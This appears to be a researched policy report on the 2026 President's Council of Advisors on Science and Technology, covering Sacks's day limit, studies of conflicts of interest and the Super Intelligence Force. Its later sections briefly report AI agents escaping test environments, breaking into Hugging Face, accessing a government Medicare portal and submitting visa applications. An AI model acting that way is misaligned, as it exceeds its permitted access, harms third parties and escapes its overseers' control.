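Sacks denied wrongdoing and called the Times article a hoax. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules for special government employees, that OGE had decided which kinds of AI investments he should sell, and that government service had cost him money. If he complied with his waivers, the critics' main complaint is about how easily the White House can grant them.

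### The 130-day limit

In September 2025, Senator Warren and seven other members of Congress sent Sacks a letter asking how many days he had worked. Special government employees get looser rules because their service is temporary, and the letter suggested that he might have passed the 130-day limit (Senator Warren's office, 2025). If he had worked every weekday since the inauguration, he would have reached it on 25 July.

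Craft Ventures said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said he counted only the days he did his government job. Under OGE's guidance, any day with more than a trivial amount of government work counts, so a few hours of calls from California could count as a day. The lawmakers asked for a list of his working days by 1 October, and he does not appear to have published one.

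Sacks's account is possible, but it leaves little room for error. Before taking the job, he said he would spend half his time in Washington. Half of all weekdays is about 130 days a year, so even a modest amount of government work from home could have put him over the limit.

Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury had also introduced a bill to tighten the rules. It would have required OGE's agreement before the White House could waive Sacks's conflicts, made his financial disclosure public, and forced him to recuse himself from more matters affecting his investments, according to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), a release from Warren's office. These changes would have addressed the conflicts more directly than counting the days he worked, since an adviser can do a lot for his own investments in 130 days.

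### How Sacks stayed on as co-chair

On 26 March 2026, the day after the White House named the council's members, Sacks told Bloomberg Television that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. "I had 130 days, we've now used up that time," he said, according to Crypto News Australia's *US Crypto Czar Steps Down, Transitions to Broader Advisory Role*. An administration official confirmed his departure as AI and crypto adviser to Mitchell (2026), who noted in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that his working days had not been consecutive. Sacks presented the change as an expansion of his role, saying that as PCAST's co-chair he could advise on "not just AI but an expanded range of technology topics," DL News reported.

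His explanation raises a problem because Trump's order gives the co-chair's position to whoever holds the post of Special Advisor for AI & Crypto, the job Sacks had apparently just left. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, described him as co-chair in that capacity. The White House announcement, which Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) quoted, simply named him co-chair alongside Michael Kratsios.

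The White House does not appear to have published an amendment to the order or any other legal basis for his position. There are several possibilities:

- Sacks may have kept the formal title of Special Advisor while giving up the daily work. He would then still be co-chair under the order, but his departure would have been less complete than it sounded.
- Trump may have made him an outside member and called him co-chair. The order does not provide for this, since it allows outside members to rise only to vice chair. It would also reduce the number of open seats from nine to eight if the Special Advisor's seat stayed reserved.
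- Trump may have made an exception to his own order. A president can amend such an order whenever he likes, and it would be difficult for anyone to challenge an informal exception in court.

If Sacks is still a special government employee, his days on PCAST count toward the same limit of 130 days in any 365, and after March he would have had to wait for some of his earlier days to drop out of that period. He would also need waivers that cover his work for the council. If he is now a representative, neither the day limit nor section 208 applies to him. He would then cover a wider range of subjects as the council's co-chair than he did as a White House adviser, with fewer restrictions.

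Sacks was still co-chair in July 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). In October the White House gave its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads its new AI task force (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). "Czar" is an informal title, but if Clayton has also formally become Special Advisor for AI & Crypto, he is a co-chair of PCAST under Trump's order.

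## Do executives on an advisory panel bias its advice?

Critics and defenders of the 2026 council have argued over whether its members' conflicts of interest will slant its advice, mostly from general principles. Researchers have tested some of those principles on drug-approval panels, on British government boards and in AI policy, with mixed results.

### The critics' argument

In a May 2026 post, the Revolving Door Project argued that PCAST lets its members "freely lobby on behalf of the tech industry's interests" without hiring lobbyists, and that their investments make the council's reports less objective. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists had objected to the members' conflicts of interest in March. Public Citizen and Senator Elizabeth Warren made a narrower complaint about David Sacks's investments.

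Some academics have raised concerns about industry advice in general. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, notes that policymakers who don't understand a technology turn to people who do, and that the dominant tech companies that supply this expertise "are not disinterested." A researcher at a European think tank, interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), warned that too many industry members on an advisory council could enable capture by industry.

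Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. The members run or own companies whose value depends partly on AI policy.
2. A panel has some control over which questions it asks, so it can avoid those that might cost the industry money.
3. Nobody on the panel has an interest in objecting, so assumptions that the whole industry shares go unchallenged.
4. The advice appears under the name of a presidential science council, which gives it more authority than the same proposals would have in a lobbyist's memo.

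The claim about the members' stakes is easy to accept, but the one about the agenda fits PCAST less well because the White House approves its topics. Members still have a good deal of freedom in how they interpret a request, whom they consult and which options they consider. If asked about AI and American workers, for example, they could study retraining programs or whether employers should pay for the layoffs they cause.

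The members' companies compete with one another, which weakens the claim that nobody would object. But several members have publicly expressed similar opinions about AI, some of which the Revolving Door Project collected. Jensen Huang and Lisa Su have both dismissed fears of an AI bubble. Marc Andreessen said large companies are overstaffed and use AI as an excuse to fire people. David Friedberg expects AI to spread wealth to its users instead of concentrating it in the biggest technology companies. A critic chose these examples, and the members may be right. Still, a council that is supposed to focus on workers would probably argue better if it included someone who doubted these opinions.

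The Project also overstated its case. It said the group lacked technical expertise, which is plainly wrong about John Martinis and Su. It said it was "obvious" that the council would not produce rigorous analysis, but it based this on who the members were, not on anything they had written.

### The defense

The administration's defense is short. Michael Kratsios wrote that PCAST "unites America's brightest minds," in a post quoted by Scientific American. More detailed arguments come from people writing about industry influence in general, including some who worry about it.

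One reply is that the government needs the companies' knowledge. Wei and colleagues wrote their paper to warn about regulatory capture, but they call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable" because it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies are doing. They add that universities lack the computing resources for research on large models. This answers the objection that panel members have a financial stake in AI, since the people who know most about advanced AI usually do.

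This is a good argument for having executives on the council, but a weaker one for giving them 12 of 13 seats. The council could also hear from companies as witnesses, and executives on the council aren't obliged to share what they know. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said AI companies already use their advantage by withholding information, such as details of how OpenAI built GPT-4.

Defenders can also say that the members' interests are well known. Readers know that Huang sells chips, so they can discount what he says about chip exports. This defense addresses the worry about borrowed authority better for a speech by Huang than for a council report, because staff write much of the report, the whole council adopts it, and readers can't tell which member a sentence came from. The private holdings of the investors on the council are also much harder to look up than Huang's Nvidia shares.

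Officials often follow panels that have no power to bind them. This weakens a third defense of the council, that it only advises, so the president can ignore bad advice and its borrowed authority does no harm by itself. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, a study of drug panels from 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA acted in line with its advisers' votes in most cases. When the two disagreed, the agency was more likely than its advisers to favor approval. Officials have followed PCAST's advice less consistently, as the spectrum and forensic science reports showed, and that advice is usually broader and easier to set aside than a vote on one drug.

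Voters elected the president, who may choose his own advisers. Presidents have long matched PCAST's members to their priorities, and other panels follow a similar pattern. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020) examined the campaign contributions of more than 1,000 randomly selected members of federal advisory committees over 21 years and four administrations. The committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones, although the law requires them to be fairly balanced.

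This answers the complaint about missing opponents by making the choice of members a political decision that voters can punish the president for, but it does not make the advice more accurate. Trump's election also does not show that voters want what the AI industry wants. In an April 2026 polling memo cited by the Revolving Door Project, Public Citizen, another critic, reported that Americans in both parties largely support stronger AI regulation.

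### Would other members be more neutral?

Dean Ball, who worked at OSTP for part of 2025, has given a broader reason to doubt the critics. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that technology companies are far from the only special interest that could sway an AI regulator. Media companies, teachers, doctors, lawyers and many other professionals might all want rules that protect their income from AI. Ball was arguing against a central AI regulator, but the point also applies to an advisory council, where a union official or a hospital executive would have something to gain too.

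University scientists are not neutral by default either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that the large majority of academic computer scientists have received money from big technology companies or worked for one. It also reports that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 proposal with 17 authors, did not disclose the commercial ties of five of them, including Meta's vice president of AI research.

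Even panel members who represent the public can have ties to industry. FDA panels include a patient representative and a consumer representative, and some of these representatives are active in advocacy groups that take money from drug companies. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives' conflicts of interest than to those of its scientists.

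These facts count against the idea that replacing executives with professors would make PCAST unbiased. But if every adviser has an interest, it matters more that the members' interests differ, and the critics' third step is that PCAST lacks this mix.

### Votes on drug-approval panels

Drug-approval panels provide the best data on whether advisers favor companies that pay them. The FDA asks outside scientists to vote on whether a drug is safe and effective, and the public transcripts record their votes and the financial ties they disclose.

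*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) studied 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a tie to an affected company. Members recused themselves only about 1 percent of the time. It then analyzed 76 meetings that had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a specific drug.

Comparing individual members required dropping the unanimous votes and the meetings where nobody had a tie. The table gives the results for the remaining meetings. A figure of 1.10 means that members with a tie were 10 percent more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug.

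| Members' financial tie | Meetings analyzed | Relative likelihood of voting for the drug | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

The result for competitors is surprising, since an adviser to a rival company would seem to have a reason to vote against the drug. The result for the drug's own maker is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA may have screened out the members with the closest ties to the maker, or that any industry tie may indicate a generally favorable attitude toward drug companies. If the second explanation is right, rivals on PCAST are less likely to check each other's bias.

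The researchers also recalculated each vote without the members who had ties. Support for the drug fell at 31 meetings, rose at eight and stayed the same at four, but no outcome changed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, FDA supporters took this as proof that the agency's conflict-of-interest policies were working. The newspaper said no result would have changed in the 221 meetings reviewed, but the vote analysis covered only 76 of them.

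Members with financial ties can change the outcome of a close vote. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which the study did not cover, members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers voted for the drugs 93 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the other members. Without the votes of those who had received fees, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

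A later and much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval (the sponsor) had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor compared with members without ties. Members who served on an advisory board for the sponsor but not for any competitor had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no clear bias.

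If a member with no ties had a 50 percent chance of voting yes, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have about a 60 percent chance, and a member on the sponsor's advisory board would have about an 83 percent chance. The type of tie matters a lot, and loyalty to one company seems to matter most.

### From drug panels to PCAST

Most PCAST executives have a much closer tie to one company than a drug company's consultant does. Under the FDA rules that Lurie and colleagues described, the agency automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in a company the meeting was likely to affect. Such a rule would bar every PCAST member who founded a large company from discussing that company's products. It is reasonable to expect at least as much bias from these members as from consultants on FDA panels, although nobody has measured it.

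Andreessen and the other investors somewhat resemble the FDA members with ties to several competitors, so they may have less reason to favor one AI company over another. But Pham-Kanter tested for bias toward a particular sponsor, and an investor with money in dozens of AI companies can still favor the industry as a whole.

In the 2006 study, removing the members with ties did not change the outcomes because the remaining members mostly voted the same way. This reassuring result applies less well to the current PCAST, where removing everyone with a company would leave nobody, since even Martinis has one, Qolab.

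PCAST members also have to agree on a text, whereas FDA advisers vote separately on a drug. In a mixed group, the need for agreement can restrain bias because one stubborn member can demand changes, but it doesn't correct an assumption that everyone shares. The FDA studies can't detect that kind of bias because they cover only what happens after the agency has chosen the question, while PCAST's critics worry partly about how the panel frames the question.

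### Do companies benefit when their executives serve?

Other researchers have studied what happens to companies whose executives get close to government. Their work does not measure whether the advice was bad, but it offers evidence on whether a seat is worth having.

Andrews and Fahey (2025), in *Business executives' service on UK government boards and firm performance*, followed 2,049 British companies from 2008 to 2021. British government departments and agencies have boards with part-time outside directors, many of them business executives. These directors attend five to eight meetings a year, for at most £20,000, and can keep their company jobs. Companies with an executive on such a board had a higher market value, higher sales and lower taxes than other companies. Most of these differences were larger for companies in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, but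 their profitability may have been weaker.

The researchers controlled for other differences between the companies, but departments probably prefer executives from companies that are already doing well, so the board seat may not have caused the success. The British boards are also more involved in the daily running of government than PCAST is. Their members advise on departments' performance and operations and can learn early about new rules and contracts. PCAST members might also hear about upcoming policy, particularly if they get security clearances, but their formal task is to write reports.

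Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the President's Friends*, used White House visitor logs from 2009 through 2015 to study executives' meetings with senior officials. The sample had 2,286 visits, according to Chief Executive's *CEOs Who Visit the White House Enjoy a Sizable Share-Price Bump*. The visitors' companies beat their expected return by 0.865 percent over 51 days, according to a Cato Institute summary. Canceled visits had no significant effect, which suggests that the meetings themselves mattered.

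After the meetings, the companies also won more government contracts and seemed to get more regulatory relief, which Brown and Huang judged by the tone of news about regulation. When Trump won the 2016 election, shares in companies with access to the Obama White House did worse than those of similar companies, apparently because investors valued that access and thought the companies had just lost it.

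This is good evidence that access to the White House is valuable. It is weaker evidence about PCAST, because the study covered all kinds of meetings and a council seat may add little for someone who already sees the president. It also doesn't show that the public lost anything, since a meeting could have helped a company by correcting an official's mistake.

*Information and influence* (Haymore, 2016), a Stanford dissertation based on interviews and several years of data, found that organizations represented on federal advisory committees were more likely to receive policy-related grants from related agencies. Haymore attributes this to agencies using committees to gather information, which lets members influence what an agency knows. This would happen even if every member were honest, because an agency that hears mainly from chip companies will know a lot about those companies' problems.

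Lee and You's *Bureaucratic Revolving Doors* studies companies connected to officials at the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates trade agreements. When people connected to a company joined the office, the company spent less on lobbying and participated less in the office's advisory committees. Companies therefore seem to treat a committee seat and a lobbyist as partly interchangeable, much as the Revolving Door Project said of PCAST. But the finding also implies that a company with good contacts inside the government needs a seat less.

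### Research on AI policy

Studies of AI policy are closer in subject to PCAST but provide less direct tests. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts in government, universities and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. They asked how the industry influences policy and counted how many interviews mentioned each method:

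- Setting the agenda: 15
- Direct advocacy, such as private meetings: 13
- Influence over academic research: 10
- Controlling what information policymakers get: 9
- The social or intellectual status of industry figures: 7
- Influence over the media: 7

Several of these forms of influence could operate through PCAST. One interviewee said elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO," and a council of famous founders makes that easier. Another, a former congressional staff member, said companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know those details better than anyone else. A science council might naturally turn a political question into a technical one, even if no one intends to help the industry.

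Yet most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. Capture is hard to establish because people first have to agree on what the public interest is, and the interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules, while fewer feared strict rules that would protect the biggest companies from competition.

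The interviews predate Trump's second term, and the sample was small and not random. The experts could say which methods they had noticed but not how much each had changed policy. Wei and colleagues also mention appointed advisory boards and independent reviews of regulations as possible safeguards against capture, so they don't treat advisory panels as harmful in themselves. It therefore makes sense to ask who sits on them.

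Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a more critical view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common were attempts to shape public debate, such as claims that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or disputed interpretations of existing laws.

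The count shows that journalists often report such behavior, but not how common it is, because the articles came from four events when people were arguing about AI rules. None of those events concerned a US advisory panel. Some of the patterns also may not affect policy. An executive who says that regulation stifles innovation may be self-interested, mistaken, correct or some combination of these.

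The most recent evidence is somewhat reassuring. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined public comments on AI submitted to federal agencies. Some scholars fear "information capture," in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, then used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited.

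Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. Businesses did not dominate the evidence in the comments. In comments of the same length, they cited fewer sources than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. All groups cited their own work, though a small number of organizations accounted for over half of these self-citations.

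The study measured what agencies received, not what they did with it. Earlier research it cites found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Anyone can send a comment, but only the president can appoint someone to PCAST. The groups that supplied the most research in the study have the least representation on the council. PCAST's staff can find the same research, but the members would have to take an interest in it.

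### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defense. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. Its 15 members also included Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive and now a member of PCAST, and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This makes it the closest precedent for the current council in subject and membership, although it also had several members from universities and government.

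Schmidt was still a major shareholder in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and an active technology investor. According to EPIC, a civil liberties group, his financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far longer than the other members' disclosures, and the government withheld all of it. EPIC also lists his large investment in SandboxAQ, a company that combines AI and quantum technology. SandboxAQ separated from Alphabet in 2022, after the commission had closed, so this example is weaker evidence than it appears.

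EPIC sued the commission in 2019 for access to its records and meetings. That December, a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 that it also had to follow FACA. The commission then held public meetings and released documents. But the suit did not lead to the release of Schmidt's disclosure form, which would have been the most useful document for judging his conflicts of interest.

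The final report, in March 2021, warned that the United States was not prepared to compete with China in AI. Its proposals included:

- raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026;
- creating a national research resource to give academics computing power and data;
- keeping American chip technology at least two generations ahead of China's;
- refusing to support a global ban on autonomous weapons.

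The AI industry stood to gain from most of this. More research money would pay to train its future employees, and a national research resource might rent much of its computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, all of which had someone on the commission. Universities would gain too. Stanford researchers had campaigned for a similar resource, and many academics who couldn't afford enough computing power supported it.

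Some outside experts disagreed with the commission. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and Data & Society, another research group, argued that the research resource could strengthen the large companies that academics were trying to escape. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, strongly criticized the commission's position on them. These disagreements do not prove that the members' investments shaped the report, since many defense officials with no AI shares also opposed a weapons ban. But they suggest that a more varied commission would have had to debate alternatives that this one could reject more easily.

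After the commission closed, Schmidt formed the Special Competitive Studies Project with the commission's vice chair, Robert Work, and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, using money from a Schmidt fund. EPIC calls the project a privatized version of the commission and quotes one of the project's blog posts, which dismissed protective AI regulation as "FOMO" and "virtue signaling." The commission lasted about three years, but it gave Schmidt, its chairman, a network and a policy agenda that he could continue to fund afterward.

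### PCAST's semiconductor report of 2022

Biden's PCAST published a report on chips, *Revitalizing the U.S. Semiconductor Ecosystem*, in September 2022, while Lisa Su of AMD and William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, were members. The report is a useful comparison because two large chip companies were represented on a council where about two-thirds of the members were academics.

Congress had already made the biggest decision. The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed that August, provided about $39 billion to support chip manufacturing and $11 billion for research and development. PCAST advised mainly on how to use the research money. It recommended a network of research centers around the country, more training for students and workers, an investment fund for chip startups and cheaper ways for them to build prototypes. It also proposed research goals, including a computer about a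 thousand times as fast as the best of the time.

AMD and Nvidia had something to gain, because both need skilled engineers and a government effort to build much faster computers would probably use their chips. However, they design chips and pay other companies to make them, so they were not obvious candidates for the manufacturing grants, and the startup fund could have helped new competitors. Universities had at least as much to gain from the research centers and training programs, and many council members worked at universities.

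Independent experts broadly agreed with the direction of PCAST's advice. A group of MIT professors had already called for more shared research facilities, support for startups and training. Their university could also expect some of the money, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the advice was sound. The Commerce Department's 2023 plan for a national semiconductor center included a startup fund and training programs, much as PCAST had suggested.

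The report therefore looks more like ordinary support for a field than a favor to two companies. It doesn't show whether the academics restrained Su and Dally, because nobody has published a record of what either proposed. Su sits on the present council too, but it has no academic majority. By May 2026 she also chaired the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which spent more than $2.6 million on lobbying in 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project.

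Membership did not guarantee the industry lasting results either. In August 2025, the Trump administration moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit the Biden administration had chosen to run the semiconductor center.

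## What has the council done, and how else do its members reach the president?

By early December 2026, more than eight months after Trump named its members, PCAST had no publicly known meetings, subcommittees or reports. Its one known assignment was a report on AI risk, which the White House's Super Intelligence Force agreed to commission in October. Meanwhile, some members dealt directly with Trump and his officials.

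### The public record since March

The Department of Energy normally announces PCAST meetings in advance in the Federal Register. A web search found no such notices from 2026, but it may have missed one, and members could have talked in a working group or an informal call that didn't require one.

Earlier councils got started faster. George W. Bush's council and Trump's first-term council both met within about a month of the first appointments, and Obama's published its first report after about four months.

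The White House said in March that the present council would focus on what new technologies mean for American workers, but the council does not appear to have published anything on the subject. Part of that work may now fall to the Department of Labor. After the task force's October meeting, its leader said that reports on AI's effects on the workforce and the economy would go to the department, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). This may be sensible, since the department employs labor economists, which PCAST lacks. The February complaint from Representative Foushee's office about PCAST's lack of public activity still seems mostly accurate.

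### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on social media on 4 October 2026. He prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence," and on 29 September he had ordered federal agencies to use his term. The force reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Four officials lead it:

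- **Jay Clayton**, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. He also runs a working group on a safety accord that AI companies signed in September, together with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.
- **Emil Michael**, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, leads the committee on reporting and response. He is to set up a system through which AI companies warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
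- **Scott Kupor**, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, leads the committee on critical infrastructure. He used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz.
- **Andrew Ferguson**, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leads the committee on law enforcement and responsibility.

The force has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it has to rely on the powers its leaders hold in their regular jobs. Ferguson's powers are the most useful. Before the force existed, he opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing involving AI.

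The leaders have warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or a failure to fix the causes, but they don't seem to want new rules. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the force would prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, notes that the White House's account of the first meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or regulations.

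### The request for a risk report

That first official meeting took place on 15 October. The force adopted its charter and agreed to commission a PCAST report on AI risk in three areas, Gold reported:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and dual-use applications;
- "model control and accountability."

The last of these presumably covers whether developers can keep their AI systems within set limits, and who is responsible when they fail. The subject was pressing by then because OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and one had accessed an Australian government Medicare portal. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

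Clayton said that David Sacks would lead a "risk study," Reuters reported. This is almost certainly the PCAST report, since Sacks co-chairs the council. Under Trump's order, PCAST answers requests from the president or its co-chairs, so Sacks can request the report even though a task force cannot.

Sacks is a questionable choice to lead the work, and not only because of his own AI investments. As Trump's adviser on AI, he worked on the administration's AI Action Plan and on executive orders to remove regulatory barriers, according to the Revolving Door Project. He also helped negotiate the deal that let Nvidia sell chips to China. A finding that the government had given too little attention to a risk would be a criticism of policies he helped write. But he knows those policies well, and Trump may be more willing to accept bad news from him than from a stranger.

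News searches turn up nothing about the study after mid-October. The White House does not appear to have said who is drafting it, which members have joined a working group, or whether outside experts will take part.

### When the report is due

Nobody has published a due date. The best guide is the task force's schedule, which allows 120 days from the adoption of its charter. If that period began on 15 October, it ends on 12 February 2027.

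Accounts differ slightly on what happens then. AFP said the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The White House said it had established the task force for 120 days, which suggests that the group will end then unless Trump extends it. In either case, PCAST's report would need to arrive before 12 February to be of much use to the people who asked for it. The council can still send a late report to the president, but the task force may no longer exist to act on it.

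PCAST will last until 30 September 2027, about seven and a half months after the force's deadline. Without the September 2025 extension, it would have expired almost three weeks before that deadline.

Four months is a short time for a report of this breadth. Obama's council spent a year on forensic science, a much narrower subject, although it reported faster on influenza. By early December, 51 of the 120 days had passed. If the present council votes in public, as is usual, the Energy Department should announce the meeting by about 28 January.

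A rushed schedule would probably give more influence to whoever writes the first draft, because busy chief executives can comment on a text in January but are unlikely to rework its argument. This makes it more important to know who the drafters are and whether they work for the government, a contractor or a member's company.

### Which members know the subjects

The council's expertise varies a good deal across the three areas, and in each, the members who know the most tend to work for companies the report could affect.

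| Area | Most relevant members | Members' companies with a stake | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | Ellison and Catz (Oracle), Dell, Brin; DeWitte and Mumgaard on power plants | Oracle, Google, Dell, Oklo, Commonwealth Fusion | Specialists in cyber defense; operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals |
| Biosecurity and dual-use applications | Friedberg (plant genetics) | Google and Meta, as model developers; possibly Ohalo | Microbiologists, physicians, public health officials |
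| Model control and accountability | Brin, Zuckerberg; Andreessen as an investor | Google, Meta, Nvidia; Andreessen Horowitz through OpenAI, xAI and Mistral | Safety researchers, independent testers, experts on legal liability |

The council is strongest on cybersecurity. Oracle and Google run large cloud services and defend them daily. Safra Catz is a trustee of In-Q-Tel, the Central Intelligence Agency's venture capital arm, so she also has some knowledge of what the intelligence agencies need. John Martinis could advise on quantum computers, which may one day break widely used forms of encryption. But unlike Biden's council, this one has no member whose main job is computer security.

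The council is weakest on biosecurity because it has no research biologist, so it would need outside experts for almost everything technical in this chapter.

The members know a lot about model control, but it is also where their conflicts of interest are most direct. Brin works on Google's AI products and Zuckerberg runs Meta, so they know how a developer decides whether a model is ready for release, but stricter testing rules would apply to their own companies' models. If the members are special government employees, both men might have to recuse themselves from a chapter about the few companies that build such models, leaving the council with nobody who develops them.

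Council members might also judge their rivals too harshly. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company has anyone on the council. Brin and Zuckerberg could gain from a report that blamed escaped agents on two careless competitors instead of treating them as a problem any developer might have. Andreessen has a reason to resist that account because his firm owns part of OpenAI, though it has also invested in OpenAI's competitors. Huang's interests are also mixed, because Nvidia has agreed to buy the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, and OpenAI is one of the largest users of Nvidia's chips.

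The choice of topics could matter as much as the members' opinions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, considered what would happen if the leading AI companies defined safety by themselves. He predicted that they would measure whether AI can develop itself automatically, how capable it is in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. Apart from self-development, these topics are close to PCAST's assignment. Nguyen wrote that national security officials would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, while civil society groups would ask whether it leaks personal information.

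The overlap is not good evidence that companies wrote the assignment, because many independent researchers also consider cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control the most serious dangers of AI. But the list leaves out several harms that ordinary users are more likely to encounter, such as risks to children and breaches of privacy. Sacks could include some of these under "accountability" if he read the word broadly.

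### Who else could assess the risks

The government has other options, most obviously the Commerce Department's center for AI safety, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff are government employees whose regular job is AI standards, so they have more time for the subject than the head of a large company does. They also don't own the companies they assess.

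The center's independence is in doubt, however. On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which carried the story, noted concerns about the center's independence. The administration has promised to avoid overregulation and might not welcome a finding that a popular model is unsafe, so staff who report to the White House may feel pressure to soften one. PCAST's members may feel similar pressure, because the president can dismiss them at any time. Neither body is well placed to contradict him, though the center's staff have less money at stake than PCAST's members.

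The FTC can require companies to hand over documents, while PCAST can only ask for them. In early October, Stan expected the FTC to send formal demands to OpenAI, Anthropic and METR within weeks. But an FTC investigation examines what particular companies did and whether they broke the law, and Ferguson may not publish much of what he learns.

Nguyen suggested that a national laboratory or federally funded research center that can test advanced models, such as Sandia National Laboratories or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, help the companies and the national security agencies agree on what to measure. PCAST could also ask such a laboratory to test the models, and limit itself to recommending what the government should do about the results. This would reduce the members' conflicts of interest, but not remove them.

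Michael's reporting system may eventually provide the best evidence, since it would collect accounts of real failures from every company that takes part. But if Sacks used his power as PCAST co-chair to ask for the incident reports, executives from Google and Meta could learn in detail how OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had failed. Companies that expected this would have a reason to report less. The council could avoid the problem by letting only its staff see the reports, or by having the task force remove company names and trade secrets first.

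### The accord of 29 September

While PCAST had produced nothing in public, one of its members reportedly helped start the administration's main agreement with the AI industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed the one-page pledge on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The signatories included Zuckerberg for Meta and Huang for Nvidia.

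The companies committed to stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of advanced AI development. The accord also encourages them to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. It has no penalties or timeline, but Trump has called it "morally binding." Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for the accord came from a conversation involving Zuckerberg. Its one source, an unnamed person familiar with the matter, said he had begun thinking about it during a state dinner the week before. The source may have wanted to flatter Zuckerberg, and the other companies presumably influenced the wording too. If the account is roughly correct, the accord went from idea to signature in about a week.

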